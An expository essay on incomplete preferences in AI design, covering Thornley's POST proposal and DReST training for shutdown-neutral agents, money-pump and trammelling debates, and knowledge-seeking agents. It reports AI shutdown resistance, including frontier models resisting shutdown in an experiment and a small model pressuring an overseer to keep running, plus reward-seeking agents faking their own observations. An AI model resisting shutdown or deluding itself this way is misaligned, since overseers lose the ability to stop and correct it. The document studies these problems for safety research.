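The most developed AI design that relies on gaps in an agent's preferences comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who uses them to stop the agent from resisting shutdown. The design starts from a theorem about agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent anyone from pressing it, and 90% if it presses the button itself. If the agent values carrying on at 8 and stopping at 3, these options are worth 5.5, 7.5 and 3.5 respectively, so it will try to prevent the press.

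Thornley's theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions, including some that are not expected-utility maximisers. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. Shifting probability from one outcome to another that the agent finds at least as good must produce a gamble it finds at least as good, and shifting probability between outcomes it finds equally good must make no difference. The agent must plan by working backwards from what it expects to do at the next step. It must not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and will reliably press the button if it prefers the future in which it stops.

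The theorem allows for an agent that has no preference between the two futures. But if the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference only when the two futures are exactly tied, and any slight improvement to one breaks the tie. An agent with complete preferences will therefore usually care whether it is shut down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that Thornley's results and an earlier theorem by Nate Soares and colleagues both rely on completeness, an assumption Thornley proposes dropping.

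### Preferences only between lives of the same length

A trajectory is one possible run of an agent, from start to shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Such an agent ranks many pairs of trajectories of the same length, so it can still prefer one way of doing a job to another. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

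The gaps in a POST robot's preferences are much wider than those in the survey robot's, which enough extra knowledge will always close. No amount of data would lead a POST robot to rank a three-hour survey above a two-hour one. This seriously restricts a knowledge-seeking agent, because longer surveys usually yield more knowledge. Campolo's starting preference for more knowledge, all else being equal, is compatible with POST only if "all else" includes the time of shutdown.

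Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Random choice is therefore part of the definition, whereas for the survey robot it was one possible response to a gap. The behavioural definition suits training, which can reward an agent's actions but not its judgements. Random choice between two options could reflect either a gap or a tie, but the small-improvement test can still distinguish them.

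Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between long and short lives without resisting shutdown half the time. Outside simple test environments, he says, an agent rarely chooses how long it will run. Usually it can only change the odds, and it should never give up anything to do so. He calls this condition Neutrality.

A later version (June 2026) of the main follow-up study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a language model drafting a speech for a mayor. The model has a 60% chance of being switched off early, when its draft would score 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of being switched off later, when its draft would score 9. It can spend time changing those chances to 30% and 70%, but either draft would then score one point less. Interfering would raise the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent doesn't interfere, because the draft would be worse whether shutdown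 came early or late.

POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave the odds of early or late shutdown alone. Suppose an agent has a set of utility functions, each of which adds a different bonus or penalty to the score if shutdown comes late, and the set includes every size of bonus and penalty. The agent satisfies POST because it ranks trajectories of the same length by score and doesn't rank trajectories of different lengths. With no bonus or penalty, interfering scores 6.5 and not interfering scores 6. With a penalty of 10, interfering scores −0.5 and not interfering scores 2. Because the utility functions rank the two options differently, the agent has no preference between them, and its choice rule determines whether it interferes. Under Bewley's rule it doesn't interfere, provided that not interfering counts as the status quo, but if it tosses a fair coin it interferes half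 the time.

Thornley therefore needs a further principle to get from POST to Neutrality. Thornley and colleagues argue for this principle by comparing an agent that violates it to a person who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from capable agents, though they accept that the argument is somewhat speculative. The agent with the set of utilities isn't obviously defeating itself, because biasing the coin is worth the price according to some of its utility functions. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces agents like that.

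### A reward for varying the length

The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent goes through the same maze many times and collects coins. The reward in each run depends on the coins it collects and on how often it has already chosen a run of that length. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs that had the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m keeps long runs from getting a higher reward just because they offer more coins. If the agent had split its earlier runs evenly, it would have used each length (i − 1)/k times by now. The reward is therefore larger for a length the agent has underused and smaller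 for one it has overused.

Suppose there are two lengths and two runs, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and about 1.05 if it switches. Switching would earn the most, but the agent can't do it on purpose because it can't tell which run it is in or remember the earlier one. Always picking the longer length earns 1.949 in total, while picking at random with equal odds earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible whichever length comes up.

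They measure these two behaviours separately. The neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p·log₂p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 bit for an even split and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

### The experiments

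The first experiments used very simple agents, which stored a separate set of action probabilities for every situation in a small maze. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The maze contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the coin worth 3 only if it presses the button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

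In a complicated task, a designer may not know m, the highest reward available at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by m. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, and a lower λ would widen the range.

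These agents learned one maze at a time, so the results couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many mazes and tested them on unseen ones. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. The paper's June version adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about eight billion parameters each and are small by 2026 standards. Each training question describes a job and offers four options, which combine a better or worse result with either the default shutdown time or extra time. The 500 test questions involve different kinds of job from the 2,048 training questions.

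| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

For the maze agents, "without DReST" means training with an ordinary reward. For the language models, it means the model before this training.

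An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so that score is further from an even split than it sounds. The higher usefulness of the DReST maze agents surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better in the mazes they had trained on, but their performance dropped more in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

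This doesn't show that an agent won't resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested that more directly by giving a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to keep running. The version with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, and the DReST version did so 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to choose between long and short runs with equal probability would also do so about 50% of the time.

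The June version's test better separates the two explanations. It gave Qwen and Llama 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, where interfering raises the expected score but lowers the score at each shutdown time. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. Before training, Qwen gave interfering an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. After training, Qwen's average was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. The share of questions on which interfering was the likelier answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. Coin-tossing can't explain why the average probabilities fell well below one half, or why Llama's, which started below one half, moved further away from it.

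In the controls, Qwen tended to interfere when doing so improved the score at each shutdown time, and was close to indifferent when interfering left the scores unchanged. Llama became reluctant to interfere even in these cases, which looks more like a general aversion to such actions than like neutrality. The June version also compares the language models only with themselves before the extra training, so some of the change may come from that training in general rather than from DReST in particular. Under Neutrality, an agent never accepts a lower score to change its odds of shutdown, but Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it picked its answers according to its probabilities.

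### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that it makes agents safer but reduces their performance too much. An agent can often do more good with a longer life, and a POST agent ignores this. In one of his mazes, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer run. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects them. A neutral agent presses it half the time, yet it still has a perfect usefulness score, because it collects whatever it can in the run length it has chosen. Thorstad adds that a designer could put any number of extra coins within reach of the longer run, and the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time.

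The loss in coins has no fixed upper limit, but with two possible lifespans and even odds it can't exceed half of what an ordinary agent would collect. In the 2024 maze, ordinary agents got a coin worth 3 and DReST agents averaged about 2.5. Cullen and colleagues had already conceded that their measure of usefulness isn't the everyday one. Expected coins would be closer to the everyday measure, but an agent that maximised them would have to prefer longer lives, which the training is meant to prevent.

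Thornley had also given a partial answer before Thorstad wrote. Agents lose by tossing a coin only when they can choose their length of life with certainty. In the real world, where they can only shift the odds, a neutral agent should act like an expected-utility maximiser that is sure it can't affect when shutdown comes. It would pursue its goals competently for as long as it ran. That removes most of the loss in Thorstad's maze, but not the loss in the mayor's speech, where a neutral agent gives up half a point of expected score. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral survey robot wouldn't spend a minute recharging when the only benefit was a longer survey. The June version leaves for future work how well neutral agents perform by the everyday measure.

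Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting resistance in dangerous situations is incomplete. Thornley's theorem assumes that agents don't care about having tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that cared about human wishes might well care, at least after someone had asked it to stop. It could also take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm.

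Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes because the task was harmless and clearer instructions mostly solved the problem.

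However, Thornley intends POST for agents that have failed to learn to care about human wishes, and Thorstad's point about requests provides no protection against them. POST might be easier to train into an agent than good values, because a trainer can see how long each run lasted and reward the agent accurately. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that it might be just as hard, which would make POST a poor backstop. They plan to compare how well agents maintain POST and other safety conditions in unfamiliar situations.

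## Whether gaps can be exploited, and whether they last

Gaps in an agent's preferences would be of little use to a designer if they led the agent to give up things it values, or if they disappeared once it learned to avoid such losses. The usual way to avoid these losses is also the main reason to suspect that the gaps won't last.

### How two unranked swaps lose something

Suppose the survey robot is on a route round the reef that will yield A+ (four units of knowledge and an intact reef). At a fork, it can cross the reef instead, which will yield B (six units and a damaged reef). It has no preference between the two, and it turns toward the reef. Just before the coral, it gets a last chance to go round. The detour has used up survey time worth one unit of knowledge, so turning back now yields A (three units and an intact reef). The robot has no preference between A and B either, and it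 turns back. It ends up with A, although it could have had A+ by staying on its original route.

This is a money pump, although the robot can lose the unit without a trader collecting it as a fee.

The robot takes the loss because it is willing to swap one unranked option for another, ignores A+ after giving it up, and doesn't plan ahead at the first fork. Changing any one of these could have prevented the loss.

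Under Bewley's inertia assumption, the robot would keep A+, but refusing unranked swaps can leave it with a worse option. Suppose it is heading for A, can switch to B, and from there could switch to A+. It refuses B because B isn't better than A at every weight, so it ends up with A even though two switches would have gotten it A+.

### A pump that works on agents who plan ahead

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds these arguments to a stricter standard. The agent must know in advance every choice it will face, because losing to someone better informed doesn't show that it is irrational. He calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The robot's two turns don't meet that condition, since the robot could just as well carry on across the reef to B. A trader who tried to exploit it might end up swapping B for A+ and earning nothing.

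Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the robot shouldn't have turned at the first fork. He assumes that making both turns is irrational, because together they exchange A+ for A. If the robot's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the turns must be a mistake. Turning back at the coral can't be a mistake, because A+ is out of reach by then and only the options still available should matter, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The mistake must therefore be the first turn, away from A+. Whether that turn was rational can't depend on what the robot does later, so it was a mistake even if the robot goes on to B.

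The lesson is a rule of precaution: don't give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something you don't prefer to it. A robot that follows this rule stays on course for A+. But Gustafsson then uses the precaution to build a forcing pump. With numbers for the robot, it looks like this:

| Choice | The robot can take | Or it can go on to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3 units, intact) | Choice 2 |
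| 2 | 2 units, intact | Choice 3 |
| 3 | B (6 units, damaged) | Choice 4 |
| 4 | 5.5 units, damaged | A+ (4 units, intact) |

The robot works backwards from the end. At choice 4 it has no preference, because A+ is worth 5 at a weight of 1 and 9 at a weight of 5, while the alternative is always worth 5.5. At choice 3, going on might lead to 5.5 units and a damaged reef, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. Precaution requires the robot to take B. At choice 2, it is in effect choosing between B and two units with an intact reef, which are unranked, so it might take either. At choice 1, going on might leave it with two units instead of three, and won't lead to anything it prefers to A. So it takes A there, although it would have reached A+ by passing up every offer.

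The robot gives up a unit of knowledge to protect itself from its later indecision. If it had no foresight and compared each offer with the A+ it would otherwise keep, it would refuse A.

This argument is much better than the simple pump because it doesn't assume the robot is ignorant or careless, but it still assumes Decision-Tree Separability. Choice 4 is risky for the robot only because it might turn down six units with a damaged reef and then accept 5.5 units with the same damage.

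### Never taking less than one has turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, the robot may turn down A+, but it must then refuse A and carry on to B.

The rule also protects the robot from Gustafsson's forcing pump. Once the robot has turned down B, it won't take 5.5 units with a damaged reef, so choice 4 leads to A+. Once it has turned down A, it won't take two units with an intact reef. The rule depends only on past choices, so it doesn't by itself stop the robot from taking A at the start. Foresight does, because going on will now lead to either B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better.

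Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forced the agent to take an option worse than another one available. The rule must have barred the better option because it was worse than something the agent had already turned down. By transitivity, the option the agent took would also be worse than what it had turned down. Everything ahead would then have been worse than what the agent turned down, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't have turned it down.

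The rule needs a limit on which past choices count. Suppose that on Monday the robot takes 20 units with an intact reef and turns down 19. If only A+ and B are available on Tuesday, the rule, read literally, bars both because both are worse than the option it turned down. Thornley's proof avoids this problem because it covers a single set of choices known in advance. A robot that plans for both days would compare the combined results.

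Gustafsson objects to any rule of this kind. He argues that once A+ is out of reach, the fact that the robot could have had it is a sunk cost, and it is hard to explain why it should still matter. But his objection is about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley wants to know how advanced artificial agents will behave. A designer can build in a memory of rejected options even if it is hard to justify as a requirement of rationality, and the robot loses nothing by its own values.

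In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. His puzzle involves a scuba holiday and a safari that nobody can compare. He suggests that preferring an option and being permitted to choose it are related in a subtler way than people usually assume. Thornley's rule is an example, because the robot isn't permitted to take A even though it doesn't prefer B to A.

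Contrary to a common claim in AI safety, Thornley found no theorem showing that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies worse than others available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern such losses. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments do concern losses caused by preferences, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with gaps.

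Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a general rule for choosing between plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and drops any that, at an earlier point, was worse than another of them. At the edge of the coral, for example, the robot drops the plan of turning back for A, because it was worse than staying on course for A+.

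Petersen doesn't require transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no loop of "at least as good" judgements in which one option is strictly better than the next. This condition is close to Jeffrey's test of coherent extendibility. Petersen proves that agents using his rule avoid both forcing and non-forcing pumps, so they never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain.

The proofs also cover uncertain outcomes. If an agent picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the result holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For an agent that predicts its own later choices, the result holds without that condition. So gaps in its preferences alone don't force a capable planner to take losses.

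### Whether the rule closes the gap

After giving up A+ for B, the robot must refuse A. Anyone who starts watching at that point will see it behave as if it ranked B above A. Such effects might add up to a complete ranking, a worry Petersen calls the Trammelling Concern.

The effect can be large. An intact reef is unranked against B if it comes with between one and five units of knowledge. Once the robot has given up A+ for B, Thornley's rule bars it from choosing any intact reef with fewer than four units. If the robot then turns down an intact reef with 4.8 units, that minimum rises to 4.8. The range in which it could choose either option has shrunk from four units to 0.2. Its values haven't changed, since it still accepts every weight from 1 to 5, but in this comparison it acts almost like a robot with a single weight of 1.

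An observer would therefore need to know the robot's range of weights, its choice rule, and what it has turned down. An observer with a record of what the robot has turned down can predict it more easily as its history grows.

People may do something similar. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to help explain the sunk cost effect and "coherent arbitrariness", in which people settle on an arbitrary value and then stay consistent with it.

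Petersen replies that following through on an arbitrary choice is different from acquiring a preference. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. Similarly, the robot had two acceptable plans, one leading to A+ and one to B. Turning twice to get A was never acceptable, so refusing A later rules out no plan that was acceptable at the start.

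That argument, which Petersen developed with Eric Chen, covers choices that the agent knows about or has assigned probabilities to. Petersen acknowledges that it is conceptual, not a formal result, but he has formal results for agents that encounter choices they had never considered. No trammelling occurs if the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, but it can occur, up to a limit, if they bring new outcomes.

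The limit depends on dividing outcomes into groups, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none in different groups. At least as many options stay open as there are groups. Thornley's shutdown design has this structure if the agent fully ranks lives of the same length. Each length is then a group, and however many choices the agent makes, the best short life and the best long life remain unranked in its behaviour as well as in its preferences.

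Petersen's limit doesn't cover the survey robot, because the robot's outcomes don't divide into separate groups. The robot ranks both A and B above an intact reef with half a unit of knowledge, yet it can't compare A with B. Another of Petersen's results still applies, which is that choice stays arbitrary among options that are unranked against each other and that no other option beats. This keeps both B and 4.8 units with an intact reef open, but it doesn't prevent the gap from narrowing to 0.2 units. Petersen's limit is therefore reassuring for agents with sharply separated kinds of outcome, but much less so for agents that hold a range of exchange rates.

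The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected more broadly, in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For a shutdown design, Wentworth wanted a gap in the agent's actual behaviour, so that it would never use resources to get its off switch pressed or unpressed. An agent that could choose either plan at the start but then actively defended its choice would be no use for this.

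Petersen answered that a single choice reveals little about an agent's preferences. An agent offered A, A+ and B might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so treating today's choice as a preference would lead to false predictions. He agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's design adds further requirements for that reason. For an observer, the disagreement is about timing, because the agent's gaps matter to any forecast until it commits to a plan, after which the plan is usually the better guide.

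### Committees that would gain by agreeing

Wentworth had earlier defended gaps in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which treats markets and committees as agents with incomplete preferences. Each member has a utility function, and the group trades only if no member objects. This is in effect the set-of-utilities rule with one member per function. No single utility function describes the group, but a trader can't money-pump it, because the group never accepts something that any member considers worse than what it has.

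In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would gain by agreeing to complete their preferences. The robot shows how this could work. Suppose it has two advisers, one with a weight of 1 on an intact reef and the other with a weight of 5, and two separate reefs to survey. By default, it will get B at the north reef and A at the south reef. It could switch to A+ in the north and to B in the south:

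| Switch | Gain at w = 1 | Gain at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| North reef, from B to A+ | −1 | +3 |
| South reef, from A to B | +2 | −2 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

The adviser who cares more about data vetoes the northern switch, and the one who cares more about coral vetoes the southern switch. Making both switches would still leave one reef alive and would give the robot an extra unit of knowledge. The advisers could arrange this by agreeing that the robot will act on a weight of 2.5. At that weight, A+ is worth 6.5, B is worth 6 and A is worth 5.5, so the robot makes both switches without further negotiation.

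Petersen told Wentworth that an agent using his own rule has no such gains left, because no other sequence of actions would predictably make it better off by its own values. That is true here because, if the robot planned both surveys together, it would reject the default plan, which is worse at every weight.

But this does little to preserve the gap in the robot's behaviour. If the robot can choose between plans by tossing coins, then a plan that covers a hundred reefs, like a single option, is best under some weight in the range unless another plan beats it. The more choices the robot plans together, the more closely its behaviour has to fit a single exchange rate, although its preferences don't determine which one. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion therefore depends on planning many choices together, not on having a committee.

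Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher, replied that the argument needs trades that are reversible and repeated. If the robot has only the north reef to survey, the advisers have nothing to exchange, and any switch makes one of them worse off. If the robot has already broken the northern coral, the northern switch is no longer possible and the deal fails. Agreeing in advance can sometimes replace repetition. If the advisers knew that the robot would face just one of the two switches, with equal odds, each would gain half a unit on average by agreeing to accept either. They would have to agree before learning which switch the robot would face, and both would have to keep to the deal afterwards.

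The deal also assumes that the two reefs are interchangeable. If the robot valued each reef for qualities the other lacked, saving the northern one wouldn't make up for damaging the southern one, and an extra unit of knowledge might not be enough to make the robot prefer the deal. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger for routine trade-offs whose results add up than for rare, irreversible choices between unlike things. A knowledge-seeking agent would face many routine trade-offs, since it would constantly weigh a little more data against a little more of something else.

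### How much pressure there is to avoid losses

Both the money pump and the committee argument show that an agent could lose something. To predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences, we also need a reason to think that someone or some process will remove those losses.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this step for AI systems roughly as capable as humans. Developers will work hard to make such systems competent, markets will favour the competent ones, and AI may help to improve its successors. These pressures might remove exploitable preferences, though Bales doubts that they would do so completely. Company boards face strong pressure to decide well, yet many use majority voting, which can produce cyclic preferences. Two of three directors might prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because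 the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

An agent gains nothing from immunity to a money pump that nobody runs. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. Most real exploitation works by other means, such as fraud, threats or better information, and complete preferences don't protect against those. Bales notes that events can also produce a losing sequence without an exploiter, as happens to the robot that turns twice. But he thinks this justifies immunity only to losses that are likely to arise naturally.

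Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. Effort spent making preferences consistent can't go towards, say, better financial reasoning, and maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any agent could manage. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits. He still expects some pressure towards behaviour that resembles expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations an agent often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk.

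Bales also points out that the money-pump case doesn't establish continuity, one of the four conditions for expected utility. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but this isn't a guaranteed loss, and Gustafsson too admits that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. Unlike Thornley, however, Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves and not how it decides, though he doesn't argue this in detail. The narrowing gap in the robot's behaviour gives this some support, because a robot that remembers rejected options can keep its gaps and avoid every loss, yet still look more and more like a robot with one weight.

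Designers can also influence how much of this pressure an agent faces. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility and that a single utility function can't capture values with no common measure. They propose tool-like systems with "locally coherent" preferences, which are consistent within a task but don't fit one utility function overall. Such a robot could trade knowledge against coral at a fixed rate throughout one reef survey and still have no general ranking of the two. Its operators could predict its choices within that survey but couldn't assume the same rate for the next one.

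## The drive for knowledge, and when more knowledge hurts

Campolo described his agent's drive for knowledge only in words, but other researchers have formally defined agents whose only goal is knowledge. Their work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable world, and more to simpler ones, then chooses the actions that maximise the expected sum of future rewards.

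AIXI values information only as a means to reward, so it can stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a simplified agent that has two buttons. One button always gives a reward of ½. The other has a 50% chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% a step, trying the uncertain button at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the button will never give a reward, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying, even if the button would have given rewards from step 101 onwards.

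### Seeking surprise and seeking information

AIXI also depends on somebody to hand out its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, replaced the rewards with a drive to explore, so that the agent needs no teacher. His agent seeks observations that it finds improbable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call it entropy-seeking. Looking one step ahead, it values an action a at

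Entropy(a) = −Σₑ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

Here e is an observation that might follow the action, Σₑ sums over all such observations, and ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigns to e, given the action and everything it has seen. −log₂ ξ(e) measures how surprising e would be, with 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 3 bits for ⅛. The formula therefore gives the average surprise. The full agent applies it to sequences of observations, up to a set number of steps ahead.

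The agent gets ξ(e) by averaging over its hypotheses about the world. If ν is a hypothesis, P(ν) its current probability and ν(e) the probability of e if ν is true, then ξ(e) = Σ P(ν) · ν(e), with the sum running over all hypotheses. An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the world is random even under the true one. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that ignores the randomness. It maximises expected information gain:

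Gain(a) = Σ P(ν) · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

The outer sum again runs over the hypotheses. If they all give the same forecast, ν(e) always equals ξ(e), the logarithm is zero, and the action has zero value.

Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely. It can toss a coin that is fair in both, or pull a lever that lights a green lamp in one world and a red lamp in the other.

| Action | Entropy | Information gain |
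|---|---|---|
| Any toss of the coin | 1 bit | 0 |
| First pull of the lever | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any later pull | 0 | 0 |

Heads has a probability of ½ in both worlds and in the agent's overall forecast, so a toss gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. The green lamp is certain in its own world but has a probability of ½ in the forecast, so seeing it gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The information-seeking agent pulls the lever once and is finished. The entropy-seeking agent finds the coin and the lever equally attractive at first, and it never needs to pull the lever as long as it can keep tossing the coin. If it had an eight-sided die, which it would value at 3 bits a roll, it would prefer rolling the die to finding out which world it was in. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

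Most real evidence is partly random, like the sonar echo that turned the survey robot away from the reef. The echo raised the robot's probability of brittle coral from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.55 bits. Silence would have lowered it to about 0.03, a gain of 0.19 bits. The robot had given an echo a probability of 0.3, so the expected gain was about 0.30 bits. The echo was informative even though it left the robot less certain, because information gain measures how far the probabilities move in either direction.

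### What the information-seeking agent learns

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it doesn't. For example, a robot that always goes round reefs may never find out what happens when it crosses one. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. It finds uncertain actions worth trying for the information alone, so it leaves an action untried only when it expects to learn little from it.

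They also showed that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A robot stuck in a crevice, seeing the same wall forever, would predict every observation perfectly, so a drive for accurate prediction could lead it to enter the crevice on purpose. An information-seeking agent has no reason to do so, because it expects to learn nothing from the wall. But its drive for information protects it only from traps that it already suspects.

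None of these ideal agents could run on a real computer. Leike and Hutter showed that a program could approximate near-optimal versions by producing guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could tell when the guesses had settled. Orseau and colleagues tested their agent in toy experiments, where it behaved as the theory predicted. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared simplified versions of several agents in a maze of ten by ten tiles. Each agent could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls, and it planned six steps ahead. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time.

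The results depended heavily on what the agents were uncertain about. In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze's layout except where the dispenser was. Once they found it, its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, which made it explore slightly more than the others. In another version, the agents were uncertain about every tile, and the information-seeking agent explored much more than the entropy-seeking ones. In one run, it passed the dispenser, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

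Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, also tested agents in a maze with a tile that produced random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at that tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

An agent of this kind is therefore curious only about questions that its hypotheses leave open. A forecaster who knows those hypotheses and their probabilities can work out where it will go next, until it runs out of things to learn and starts to wander. That can happen quite soon, because an agent that is uncertain only between two equally likely worlds has just one bit of information to gain.

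### Observations an agent can fake

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They consider what four kinds of agent would do with one:

- A reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum. If it expects an average reward of ½ without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
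- A goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that count as reaching its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that it can predict without error.
- A knowledge-seeking agent makes no lasting use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

The difference between the last two matters for Campolo's design because his example of gathering knowledge was building models that predict future events accurately. An agent rewarded for correct predictions could succeed by blinding itself, whereas one rewarded for information gain would have to keep observing the world.

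Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows how its environment works. They used the 2011 type of agent, whose utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of its whole history h. Orseau acknowledged that this agent's attraction to noise is close to self-delusion. The 2013 agent is more plausibly immune to self-delusion. But an agent that is hard to fool can still be unsafe, since one that wants real information about coral may break the coral to get it.

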